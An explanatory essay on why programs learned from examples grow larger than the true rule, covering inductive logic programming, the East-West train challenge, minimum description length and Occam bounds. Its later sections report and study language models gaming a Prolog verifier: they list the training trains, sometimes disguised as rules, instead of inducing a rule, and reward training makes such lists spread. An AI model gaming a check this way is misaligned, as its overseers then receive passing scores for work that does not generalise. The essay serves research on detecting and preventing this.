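# Complexity bias in programs learned from examples

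## Learning a program from examples and how a verifier scores it

Program induction is the task of finding a program, or a logical rule, that explains a set of examples and should also hold for new ones. In a standard exercise, some toy trains go east and others go west. The learner gets a description of every car, including its colour, length and roof, and has to say why the eastbound trains go east. One possible answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

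Turney's *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming* traces the puzzle to Ryszard Michalski, who devised ten such trains in the 1970s. It also analyses the East-West Challenge, a public contest in 1994 that added ten more. The puzzle is now also used to test language models. In *SLR*, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) built SLR-Bench, a benchmark of about 19,000 train tasks. The easiest tasks have two trains and a rule with one condition, and the hardest have 32 trains and a rule with five conditions.

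### The task and its vocabulary

In programming by example, the examples are pairs of inputs and outputs. According to Li and Ellis (2024) in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, the program is usually required to reproduce every given output exactly, and it succeeds if it also produces the right outputs for further inputs whose answers the learner never saw. The best-known product that does this is FlashFill in Microsoft Excel. A user shows how a few dates or names should look after reformatting, and FlashFill writes a small text-editing program that reformats the rest in the same way.

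Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logic programs, which are sets of facts and if-then rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define an ILP task by three sets: background facts, positive examples and negative examples. In the trains task, the background facts list the cars and their properties, the eastbound trains are the positive examples, and the westbound trains are the negative ones. A hypothesis is complete if, together with the background facts, it entails every positive example, and consistent if together they entail no negative example. "Every train is eastbound" is complete but not consistent, and "no train is eastbound" is consistent but not complete. Programming by example uses "consistent" in a broader sense that is more useful for comparing systems, where a consistent program gives the right answer on every training example, positive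 or negative.

Genetic programming works on the same problem with a population of candidate programs. It alters and recombines them at random, and makes more copies of those with better scores. A language model reads the examples in its prompt and writes a program, often many times. The model that Li and Ellis trained for this almost never wrote a correct program on the first try. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, and a filter discarded the programs that contradicted the examples.

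In a benchmark, the experimenter usually chooses a program first and generates the examples from it. The SLR-Bench generator, for example, produces a rule, draws trains at random, labels each one by applying the rule, and stops when it has enough trains with each label. This rule is the ground-truth program, which is known to the experimenter and hidden from the learner. An Excel user has no such program to provide, so comparisons with a ground-truth program come mainly from artificial tasks.

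### What the verifier checks

A verifier is an automatic check that runs a proposed program and returns a score, usually pass or fail. The SLR-Bench verifier runs the proposed rule in the logic programming language Prolog. It returns 1 if the rule entails every eastbound train and no westbound train, and 0 otherwise; a separate partial score gives the share of trains that the rule classifies correctly. The verifier does not compare the proposed rule with the ground-truth rule, because reordering a rule's conditions or renaming its variables changes its text but not its meaning, and comparing texts would reject many correct answers. The rule's length does not affect the score, although the prompt asks for the shortest correct rule.

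This is an extensional check: it tests a program's answers on the given examples only and is blind to how the program reaches them. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, illustrate the consequence with two trains. The first, `train0`, has a red car and goes east. The second, `train1`, has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is a rule:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

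In words, a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and the colour of C is red. The other answer only repeats the labels:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

A program of this second sort is an enumeration, which lists the training cases and their labels instead of giving a rule. Both programs pass. If a third train has a red car, the rule classifies it as eastbound. The enumeration doesn't include that train, and Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so the train is classified as not eastbound. Real systems produce such lists. On one SLR-Bench task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini returned the names of the eastbound trains, `train0` to `train9`, as bare facts.

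Many language models are also trained on a verifier's scores, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1; most open reasoning models now use the method. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and the verifier scores each 0 or 1. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely. If the group contains both the red-car rule and the list, both score 1 and training reinforces them equally, so lists can become more common where rules are hard to find.

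An experimenter can test whether a program has learned a general rule or only a list of the examples by running it on held-out cases, which were kept from the learner. A harder test uses out-of-distribution cases, which differ systematically from the examples, for instance in size or length. Cropper and Dumančić cite a neural system that learned to add 10-digit numbers and still worked on 20-digit numbers, but its accuracy dropped drastically at 100 digits. A learned sorting program in their survey, by contrast, works on lists of any length.

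Researchers also apply "out-of-distribution" to whole tasks. Li and Ellis trained a model on drawing programs of up to 12 lines and tested it on tasks that required longer ones. This measures how well the learner handles unfamiliar problems, not how well one finished program handles unfamiliar inputs.

### Why the examples leave the answer open

Suppose three yes/no attributes describe a train: whether it has a red car, a long car, and a roofed car. There are 2³ = 8 possible descriptions. A labelling assigns east or west to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. The lecture slides *ECE595 / STAT598* use the same numbers to discuss whether learning is feasible. Each labelled example with a new description rules out half of the remaining labellings, so five such examples leave 8 of the 256.

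| Red car | Long car | Roofed car | Given label | Red-car rule | List of eastbound descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | east | east | east |
| yes | no | no | east | east | east |
| no | yes | yes | west | west | west |
| no | no | yes | west | west | west |
| no | yes | no | west | west | west |
| yes | yes | no | not given | east | west |
| yes | no | yes | not given | east | west |
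| no | no | no | not given | west | west |

The five examples settle the first five rows. The last three can take any combination of east and west, which gives the eight remaining labellings. All eight earn full reward from an extensional check. For each unseen description, four of them give east and four give west, so a learner with no preference among the eight can do no better than chance on it.

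Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit a set of observations. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs observed, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and at every unseen input they split equally among the k outputs. In the paper's example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the three observations map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. One of them returns its input unchanged and so gives 0 for 0, while a cubic formula that also fits gives 9.

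The data can't break the tie, so the learner needs an inductive bias, which is any restriction or preference it brings to the examples. If a learner can only express rules about a single attribute, for example, the red-car rule is the only candidate left in the table above. FlashFill depends on such a restriction, because its designers limited it to a small language of common text operations. Ebtekar and colleagues add that past experience cannot supply the first inductive bias, since learning which biases work is itself a learning problem and the same count applies to it. A preference for short programs is the most discussed candidate for an inductive bias.

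The East-West Challenge shows that programs can fit every example and still differ widely in accuracy on new ones. Its organisers labelled 20 trains with a rule of their own, "Theory X", and asked for the smallest Prolog program that classified all 20 correctly. Turney later ran the seven best entries on 100 new trains. All seven had classified the original 20 correctly and were similar in size, but their agreement with Theory X on the new trains ranged from 47% to 90%, with several doing about as well as chance on a two-way choice.

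### Measuring size

Program size is a count of a program's parts, and research groups count different parts. In ILP the usual unit is the literal, a single statement such as `car_color(C,red)` or its negation. Some groups count clauses, each of which is one rule or one fact. The East-West Challenge added up clauses, terms (the arguments inside the brackets) and atoms (the statements themselves). *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests language models on formulas of first-order logic and counts the nodes in a formula's syntax tree, which shows how the formula is built from its symbols. Li and Ellis sort their drawing programs by lines of code. Characters are the crudest unit and the easiest to apply to any language.

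Even when program length is measured in literals, it depends on which literals are counted. *Logical reduction of metarules* (2019) gives a target program for the trains task, "the train has a long carriage with two wheels and another with three wheels". Its body, the part after the "if", has six literals, and counting the conclusion makes seven. In SLR-Bench, Helff and colleagues don't count `has_car` because it only links a train to its cars, and by their convention the same program has length four.

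These choices matter as soon as someone divides the size of a learned program by the size of the ground-truth program. Take the red-car rule as the ground truth and a list of ten eastbound trains as the learner's answer:

| Unit | Red-car rule | List of ten trains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body literals | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All literals | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Clauses, one per line | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Clauses + terms + atoms | 9 | 30 | 3.3 |
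| Characters, without spaces | 44 | 180 | 4.1 |

A ratio of program sizes means little unless the unit and the language are stated. The list is ten times the size of the rule in lines and about four times its size in characters. It has zero body literals, because a bare fact has no body, so a study that counted only those would record the list as the shorter program. Program size also depends on the vocabulary available. Cropper and Dumančić describe a decryption program that becomes smaller once the background includes `map`, a ready-made operation that applies a step to every item of a list.

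Batzoglou calls a correct formula bloated if it has over 25 more nodes than the formula that generated the labels, using a fixed margin rather than a ratio. This has the odd effect of allowing proportionally more extra nodes for small targets. A correct formula can be three and a half times the size of a 10-node target without counting as bloated, but only one and a half times the size of a 50-node target.

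Complexity bias is a learner's tendency to return consistent programs that are larger than the ground-truth program. A long program that fails the check is an ordinary error. Identifying the bias requires a known ground truth, the same unit for both sizes, and results from many tasks, since one oversized answer could be an accident. The ground-truth program may not be the smallest that fits. Theory X had size 19 in the contest's unit, and the winning entry had size 16. A larger program can also be correct. For example, "It has a red car, or a car that is both red and long" is longer than the red-car rule but classifies every possible train the same way.

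Researchers disagree about what to make of this tendency. Some hold that learners should prefer short programs, because a short program that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck. Others blame the verifier, arguing that learners return lists because it accepts them and that it should be changed to reject them. Still others doubt that length is a good guide to truth, since it varies with the language and the true program may itself be long. The dispute, and the practical choice between penalising length and strengthening the verifier, depend on whether length itself predicts failure on new cases or only tends to accompany it, and on whether learners also return programs that are too short.

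## The case for the shortest program that fits the examples

The oldest rule for choosing among programs that fit the examples is to take the shortest, a version of Occam's razor. Its defenders rely on two arguments. One is based on giving short programs a higher probability before seeing any examples. The other requires no assumptions about which programs are probable, and is based on counting how many could fit the examples by luck.

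### Weighting programs by their length

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned every sequence of symbols a probability before seeing any data. The probability depends on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and on the lengths of the inputs that make this machine print the sequence.

If someone writes a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves that chance. The prior probability of a sequence is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that print it. The probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1 because no program may be the beginning of a longer one.

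Suppose the red-car rule takes 20 bits and a list of the eastbound trains takes 100. The rule then starts with 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times the weight of the list. Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gives to the observed labels. For a program with definite answers, that probability is 1 if it fits every example and 0 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule therefore removes the programs that fail and leaves the others in their original proportions. Each new eastbound train widens the gap between the rule and the list, because the list needs another entry.

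Solomonoff's method predicts by a weighted vote among all the programs that fit the examples, with the shortest program given more weight than any other. The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence is called the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrey Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea independently. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* names Gregory Chaitin as the idea's third inventor. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the sequence itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every sequence, because there is no general way to tell whether a shorter candidate program will ever finish running.

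*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends Solomonoff's method as a formal account of inductive reasoning in general. The method is incomputable, so a practical learner needs a computable alternative.

### Learning as compression

Jorma Rissanen supplied a usable version in 1978 with the principle of minimum description length (MDL). The learner chooses the hypothesis h that minimises

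L(h) + L(E|h)

where L(h) is the length of the hypothesis and L(E|h) is the length of the examples E when described with its help.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have descriptions of 20 trains, ten of which go east, but only the sender has the labels saying which ones do. Sending the labels one by one takes 20 bits. If the two have agreed on 32 possible one-property rules, naming one of them takes 5 bits, and a rule that classifies every train correctly needs nothing more. If the rule is wrong about one train, saying which one takes another 4.3 bits. A list of the eastbound trains picks out one of the 184,756 ways to choose ten trains from 20, which takes 17.5 bits. This saves only 2.5 bits over sending the labels, and only if the receiver already knows that exactly ten trains go east.

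MDL does not require the world to be simple. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, it rests on the ideas that any regularity in data can be used to compress the data and that learning means finding such regularities. Rissanen refused to assume that a true distribution generated the data. In this view, "noise" is only the part of the data that the current hypothesis fails to compress, and a better hypothesis might compress it.

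Chris Wallace's minimum message length (MML) is a close relative that does use probabilities. The first part of the message costs −log₂ P(h) bits and the second −log₂ P(E|h), so the shortest message belongs to the hypothesis with the best combination of prior probability and fit. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, work through an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 9. The numbers 2 and 5 are positive examples and 3 is a negative one. The hypothesis is that a number qualifies if it is prime:

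- Naming the property "prime" costs 2 bits, because about a quarter of the background facts concern primes.
- Stating how reliable the rule is costs 6.5 bits, and stating how many of the examples it covers costs 3.6. This brings the hypothesis to 12.1 bits.
- The rule covers four numbers (2, 3, 5 and 7), of which three appeared as examples. There are four ways to choose three of them, so this costs 2 bits.
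- The labels, two that agree with the rule and one that does not, cost 3.4 bits.

The total is 17.5 bits. Without any rule, a sender could name three of the ten numbers and label each one in about 10 bits, so by this comparison three examples are too few to justify the hypothesis. A longer hypothesis is justified only if it shortens the description of the examples by more bits than it adds.

### Why a short program rarely fits by luck

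Solomonoff's prior makes short programs more probable by assumption, but the second argument needs no such prior. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a fast method for finding nearly the shortest hypothesis that fits the examples also achieves learning as the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined it, meaning that its output is probably almost right on new cases from the same source.

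Kearns and Vazirani give the proof in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. Let H be the set of programs the learner might return, and |H| the number of programs in it. Let m be the number of examples, drawn independently from one source. Let ε be the highest acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ the highest acceptable probability that the examples are misleading.

1. Take one program with an error rate above ε. It is right about a random example with a probability below 1 − ε.
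2. The probability that it is right about all m examples is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. H contains at most |H| such programs. The chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is no larger than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. Setting this to be no larger than δ and taking logarithms gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every program in H that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. This guarantee holds regardless of which of these programs the learner picks or how it searched for them.

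Limiting program length keeps |H| small, because there are few short programs. For example, fewer than 2²¹ strings have 20 bits or less. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives (21 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 176 examples.

| Longest program allowed | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 176 |
| 50 bits | 384 |
| 100 bits | 731 |
| 1,000 bits | 6,969 |

Each extra bit of program length adds about seven examples to the number the bound requires, so a program that just lists its examples gets no guarantee at any sample size. Storing an example with n yes/no attributes and a label takes n + 1 bits, so a list of m examples takes (n + 1)m bits. The bound then requires about 7(n + 1)m examples, which is always more than m.

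Kearns and Vazirani note that finding the shortest program is often computationally hard. The learner only needs a program whose length grows more slowly than the data, in proportion to m^β for some β below 1, where m is the number of examples. The number of examples required rises with the exponent 1/(1 − β), which is 2 when β is 0.5 and 10 when β is 0.9. As β approaches 1, the program becomes nearly as long as the data and the guarantee disappears.

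A case from the same chapter, with numbers filled in, shows how much a limit on length can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose 30 yes/no attributes describe each train and the rule is a conjunction, a set of conditions that must all hold. A conjunction can require an attribute, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3³⁰ conjunctions, and the bound requires 360 examples. Only 1,801 conjunctions have at most two conditions, and 105 examples are enough for those. To find a short conjunction, the learner can first collect every condition that all the positive examples satisfy, then repeatedly keep the one that rules out the most remaining negative examples. The result may be longer than the true rule by a factor of at most about log m, which grows slowly enough for the theorem to apply.

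### Compression in Progol and minimal programs in Popper

ILP researchers adopted the preference early. In *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, Muggleton (1995) gives a program P that takes |P| bits the prior probability 2^(−|P|). He also treats the list of examples, E, as a hypothesis, and Progol uses it as the baseline for any rule. The compression of a rule H is |E| − |H|, the number of bits it saves over the list, and a rule that explains all the examples is 2^(|E|−|H|) times as probable as the list. If a rule with three atoms replaces ten facts about eastbound trains, it saves seven atoms. Even at one bit per atom, the rule would be 128 times as probable. Muggleton concludes that the hypothesis with the most compression has the highest posterior probability and the highest expected accuracy on new cases.

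Two earlier systems, Duce and Cigol, accepted a learning step only if it shortened the program, which kept them from reaching some good programs. For example, a recursive definition of multiplication is shorter than a large set of worked multiplications, but reaching it takes several steps, and only the last one shortens the program. Progol builds whole rules instead. It starts from one positive example, constructs the most specific rule that explains it, and searches from general rules towards that specific one. According to Imperial College London's *Progol* page, this search provably returns the solution with the most compression in its search space. If no rule is shorter than the examples it explains, Progol reports "no compression" and returns no rule.

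The guarantee covers one rule at a time. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* that a program built greedily from the best individual rules may not be the smallest overall. The later system Popper searches for the smallest whole program. It tests programs in Prolog in order of size, starting with one literal. Each failure narrows the search. For example, if a program wrongly covers a westbound train, every more general program does too, so Popper discards those without testing them. It also combines small programs that each cover some of the positive examples, and keeps searching until no smaller program can fit.

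Many other ILP systems now look for the smallest consistent program. Hocquette and Cropper (2026) list several in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, although in their experiments the smallest program did not always have the lowest error on new cases.

### Counting literals against errors

Popper requires a perfect fit, so one mislabelled train can force it to return an oversized program or none. To tolerate errors in the data, an ILP system needs a version of Rissanen's formula, and researchers disagree about how to measure L(E|h) for logic programs. In 1992 Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain proposed in *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy* to include the proofs that derive the examples from the hypothesis. Hocquette and colleagues use a simpler measure in MaxSynth, their extension of Popper:

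cost = size + false positives + false negatives

A program's size is the number of literals in it. A false positive is a westbound train that the program classifies as eastbound, and a false negative is an eastbound train that it misses. *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (2025) uses the same cost function.

The table gives the cost of four programs for the trains task, assuming the red-car rule is true and the language allows a program to name individual trains. The empty program classifies no train as eastbound.

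| Eastbound trains | Westbound trains | Red-car rule | List | Empty program | "Every train is eastbound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Each literal and each error adds one point to a program's score, and lower is better. With ten eastbound trains, the rule scores 3 and the list scores 10. With two, the list scores 2 and beats the rule, and with three, they tie. The list always ties with the empty program, because naming an eastbound train adds one literal and leaving it out adds one error.

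A preference for short programs protects against lists only when there are enough examples. In the two-train example that Helff, Delfosse and colleagues use to illustrate gaming, the list has two literals and the intended rule has three, so a learner that minimised size would return the list. A defender of short programs can accept this result, since two labels are weak evidence for any rule.

Long rules need more evidence, even when they are true. Hocquette and colleagues prove that a program can never have the lowest cost if its literals outnumber the positive examples it covers, because the empty program has a lower cost. The rule about a long carriage with two wheels and another with three has seven literals, so it must cover at least eight eastbound trains to have a lower cost than the empty program.

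The same arithmetic applies to a mislabelled train. Suppose someone has recorded a train without a red car as eastbound by mistake. Ignoring the train adds one error to the red-car rule's total, and adding a fact that names it adds one literal, so the two options tie at 4. An addition to the program lowers the total only if it removes more errors than it adds literals. Users can weight the three terms to change this balance. In the paper's experiments, MaxSynth could handle training data with up to 30% noise.

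The last row of the table shows that the shortest program can be far too general. If all the examples are positive, "every train is eastbound" makes no errors and has size 1, so it is preferred. Muggleton met this problem in Cigol and suggested multiplying the weight 2^(−|H|) by (1 − g)ᵐ, where g is the share of all possible cases that the hypothesis covers. "Every train is eastbound" has g = 1, so its weight is zero.

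The MML score of Sharma and colleagues has a similar effect, because the message must also identify which cases appeared as examples. If 500 of 1,000 possible trains have a red car, identifying ten examples takes about 78 bits among all 1,000 trains and about 68 among the 500. The red-car rule therefore saves about ten bits, one for each example, and with enough examples the savings outweigh the rule's greater length. In their tests, MML did better than the size-plus-errors cost mainly when examples were few or one-sided.

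### The East-West Challenge

Donald Michie, Muggleton and two colleagues ran the East-West Challenge, a set of three competitions. The first was to find the smallest program that classified the 20 trains. Turney reports 63 entries, of which 39 remained after the organisers removed those that were too complex or inconsistent. The sizes of these 39 ranged from 16 to 43, measured by the contest's count of clauses, terms and atoms. Bernhard Pfahringer won with an efficient exhaustive search of the space of Prolog programs.

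Turney's own entry came from a system that penalized size. It described every train by 1,199 yes/no features and gave each feature a penalty based on the Prolog code needed to express it, such as 5 for "has an elliptical car" and 7 for "has a short closed car". The penalty for a wrong classification was 1,000, enough to eliminate any candidate that made mistakes. The resulting program has size 19. It classifies a train as eastbound if it has a short closed car, or if it has four cars, one of them U-shaped, and carries a circular load.

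The second competition used small size as a standard of correctness. Entrants labelled 100 new trains, and the organisers accepted the answers given by either the hidden rule (Theory X) or any program in the smallest quarter of the first competition's entries. Three entrants submitted the same theory to both competitions, and each scored 100% when judged against their own program. Pfahringer's program was the tie-breaker, and Turney won.

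Judged against Theory X alone, the smallest program, Pfahringer's, was right about 80 of the 100 new trains. Four entries tied for second place at size 19. Turney's was right about 90 of the trains, and the other three were each right about 50, which is no better than guessing.

The counting argument predicts this kind of trouble. A rule that classifies half of all trains correctly has about a one in a million chance (2⁻²⁰) of fitting 20 random ones. But Turney's 1,199 features form 718,201 pairs, and joining each pair with "and" or with "or" already gives 1.4 million rules, so a search through them can easily find one that fits by luck. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires 30 examples even for a single program chosen in advance, so 20 trains could not have guaranteed 90% accuracy. The contest is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

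### A language fixed in advance and a single source of examples

Both arguments require the learner to settle on a language before seeing the labels. Suppose someone looks at the labels first and then adds a background property, `group_a`, that holds for exactly the ten eastbound trains. The program

`eastbound(T) :- group_a(T).`

has two literals, one fewer than the red-car rule, and it is the list under another name. The bound rules this move out, because H must contain every program the learner could have returned. A learner that may define any such property after seeing the labels can produce any labelling of m trains, so |H| is at least 2ᵐ and the guarantee disappears.

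Solomonoff discussed in 1964 how far the method depends on the choice of machine. The standard reply is that any universal language can imitate any other through a translator program, so changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. This difference hardly matters for a million observations, but for 20 trains, a translator of a few hundred bits would be longer than all the information in the labels.

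The probabilistic argument also depends on an appropriate prior. Muggleton's result assumes that the teacher picks programs with probability 2^(−|P|) and that the learner knows this. He acknowledges that such a teacher would, on average, choose programs containing extremely little information. Still, a learner of logic programs needs some assumption of this sort. Muggleton cites a proof that the class of all logic programs is not learnable in Valiant's sense if every distribution over programs is allowed, whereas programs with limited running time are learnable under fairly broad families of priors.

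The counting argument needs no prior over programs, but the training and test examples must come from the same source. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, part of a dispute among philosophers over whether the theorem justifies Occam's razor, describes its setting as noiseless samples drawn independently from the same distribution. The East-West Challenge did not meet the same-source condition, because ten of its trains were Michalski's and the other ten came from a generator Muggleton wrote.

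Even a very short program can fail when the source of examples changes. If the source produces only trains with up to four cars, a program that is right about all of those and wrong about every longer train has an error rate of zero on that source. The bound holds for this program but gives no information about how it will do on trains with six cars.

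## The case that the verifier is at fault

The arguments for short programs depend on the learner comparing programs by size. Training on an extensional check does not encourage a language model to do this, because the score does not depend on size. Critics of such checks therefore treat length as a symptom of a faulty check. A model writes a list because the check accepts lists, and the list is long because it needs an entry for every eastbound train.

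### Expected rewards for rules and lists

Suppose a model looking for the true rule finds it one time in ten, and a list of the eastbound trains always passes. Looking for the rule then has an expected reward of 0.1, while writing the list has a reward of 1. The list requires no inference, since the prompt already contains the names of the trains and their labels.

Training can turn this difference into a tendency to write lists. Suppose a group of 20 answers to one task contains ten lists, all of which pass, and ten attempts at a rule, only one of which passes. The average score is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so Group Relative Policy Optimization gives each passing answer an advantage of +0.90 and each failing answer −1.11. The correct rule gets the same +0.90 as each list, but the ten attempts at a rule average −0.90. The update therefore makes lists more likely and attempts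 at a rule less likely.

A model that finds the rule half the time is under the same pressure, because 0.5 is less than 1. The difference disappears only on tasks where the model nearly always succeeds, and even there the reward doesn't favor the rule. If all 20 answers pass, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The training recipe in *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, leaves such groups out.

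A model that looks for the rule and writes a list only if the search fails scores 1 on every task, the same as a model that always writes lists. If only reward mattered, a model using this mixed strategy would give lists on exactly the tasks where it could not find a rule.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make the argument in general terms in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If p is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). Training raises p, which doesn't depend on q. If p rises from 0.40 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.25 to 0.60, the average reward goes up by half, but the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.30 to 0.24.

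Whether q rises depends on how the model's parameters link the different kinds of answer. Let s_G be the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of correct answers, and let s_H and s_N be the same for accepted errors and for rejected answers. Moya and colleagues assume smooth training with exact gradients and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Under those assumptions, q grows if and only if

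(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term containing q is never negative, and for given directions it increases with q, so accepted errors tend to reinforce themselves. The other term can be positive or negative, depending on whether training can encourage correct answers without also encouraging failed attempts.

If the model can only choose between searching and listing, and a search succeeds one time in ten regardless of training, then anything that encourages successful searches encourages failed ones equally. In that case s_G equals s_N, the first term is zero, and the share of lists always grows. If training can instead adjust the probabilities of correct rules, lists and failed answers separately, the first term is −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 2. The share of lists then grows only if q is above one half, meaning that lists already outnumber correct rules. In the group of 20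 answers, lists outnumber rules ten to one, so their share grows under either assumption.

In simulations on simple choice problems, Moya and colleagues found that whether correctness rose or fell depended on how many accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness rose along with reward. When 30% were wrong, it rose for a while and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell throughout.

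### The renaming test

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues looked for this behaviour in existing models. Their method, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, runs each answer on the original task and again on a copy in which every train and car has a new name. `train0` might become `t1` and `car0` become `c1`, while colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same. The red-car rule works equally well on the renamed trains. A list containing `eastbound(train0)` fails because the copy has no `train0`. An answer that passes with the original names and fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on closed models, whose weights and reasoning outsiders can't inspect.

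The test set has 1,000 SLR-Bench tasks, 50 for each of 20 difficulty levels, grouped into four tiers of 250. As Helff and colleagues describe the benchmark, levels 1 to 5 use pairs of trains that are nearly identical except in the attributes that matter to the rule. From level 6 the trains are random, and a language model helps to write 30% of the rules, which brings in arithmetic and recursion. The vocabulary for describing trains also grows with the level. The prompt asks for a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.`

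Each model gave one answer per task. The table shows how many shortcuts some of the models gave in each tier. The last two columns cover the hardest tier. They give the percentage of tasks on which the answer passed with both sets of names, and the percentage of the remaining tasks on which the model gave a shortcut.

| Model | Levels 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | Solved, 16–20 | Shortcuts among unsolved, 16–20 |
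|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% | 76% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
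| Ministral 3 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, found a rule for 3% of the hardest tasks and gave a shortcut on another 74%. A check that used only the original names would have passed GPT-5 nano on about 77% of these tasks and GPT-5 on about 50%, ranking the weaker model higher.

The shortcuts took two forms. Some were bare facts naming the eastbound trains, which break the prompt's instruction to write a rule. Others have the form of a rule, such as this answer from GPT-5, abbreviated here:

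`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ...; has_car(T,car10_1).`

The semicolons mean "or". Each car belongs to one train, so a rule that names cars is a list of trains in another form. Helff and colleagues consider these disguised lists the more worrying kind, because a reader could mistake them for real rules. They suggest that the models may have learned to conceal the shortcut, but the answers alone can't establish this, because a model trying to follow the required form would write the same thing.

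Shortcuts were much more common on hard tasks, as the reward arithmetic predicts. Across all models, Helff and colleagues count 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20, although the entries in their table add up to 41 and 459. GPT-5 nano produced 331 of the shortcuts on the harder levels.

The number of shortcuts also rose with the amount of reasoning GPT-5 mini did before answering. The model gave no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that extra computation may go into finding ways past the verifier. But the model also found many more true rules at higher effort. In the hardest tier, it solved about 20 tasks at low effort and about 110 at high effort, while its shortcuts rose from none to 59.

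### Training one model against two checks

The counts show which models write lists but not why. To test the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They used the standard Olmo 3 training recipe on SLR-Bench tasks for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy received its reward from the extensional check and the other from the renaming check. Each run took about 48 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 processors.

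The researchers scored both copies with both checks throughout, with a maximum reward of 10. In the copy trained on the extensional check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. If each answer scored either 0 or 10, a gap of that size would mean about a third of the answers were lists. In the copy trained on the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

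This is the best evidence that the verifier is at fault. The two runs started from the same model and used the same tasks, so the habit of listing came from the reward. The late start also fits this explanation, because lists can spread only after the model has produced some by chance. Once they are a substantial share of the passing answers, each update favours them further.

Helff and colleagues ran the experiment once with each check, on a 7-billion-parameter model and one type of puzzle, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. They also trained the model directly on the tasks where the lists appeared. The models in the table may never have been rewarded for an SLR-Bench answer, so the same explanation applies to their lists only if they learned a similar habit from other tasks and carried it over.

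### Which models write lists

Helff and colleagues report that some models trained with RLVR write lists, while none of the models trained without it do. This comparison depends on knowing how each model was trained, but in their table they mark the training method as presumed for every OpenAI model.

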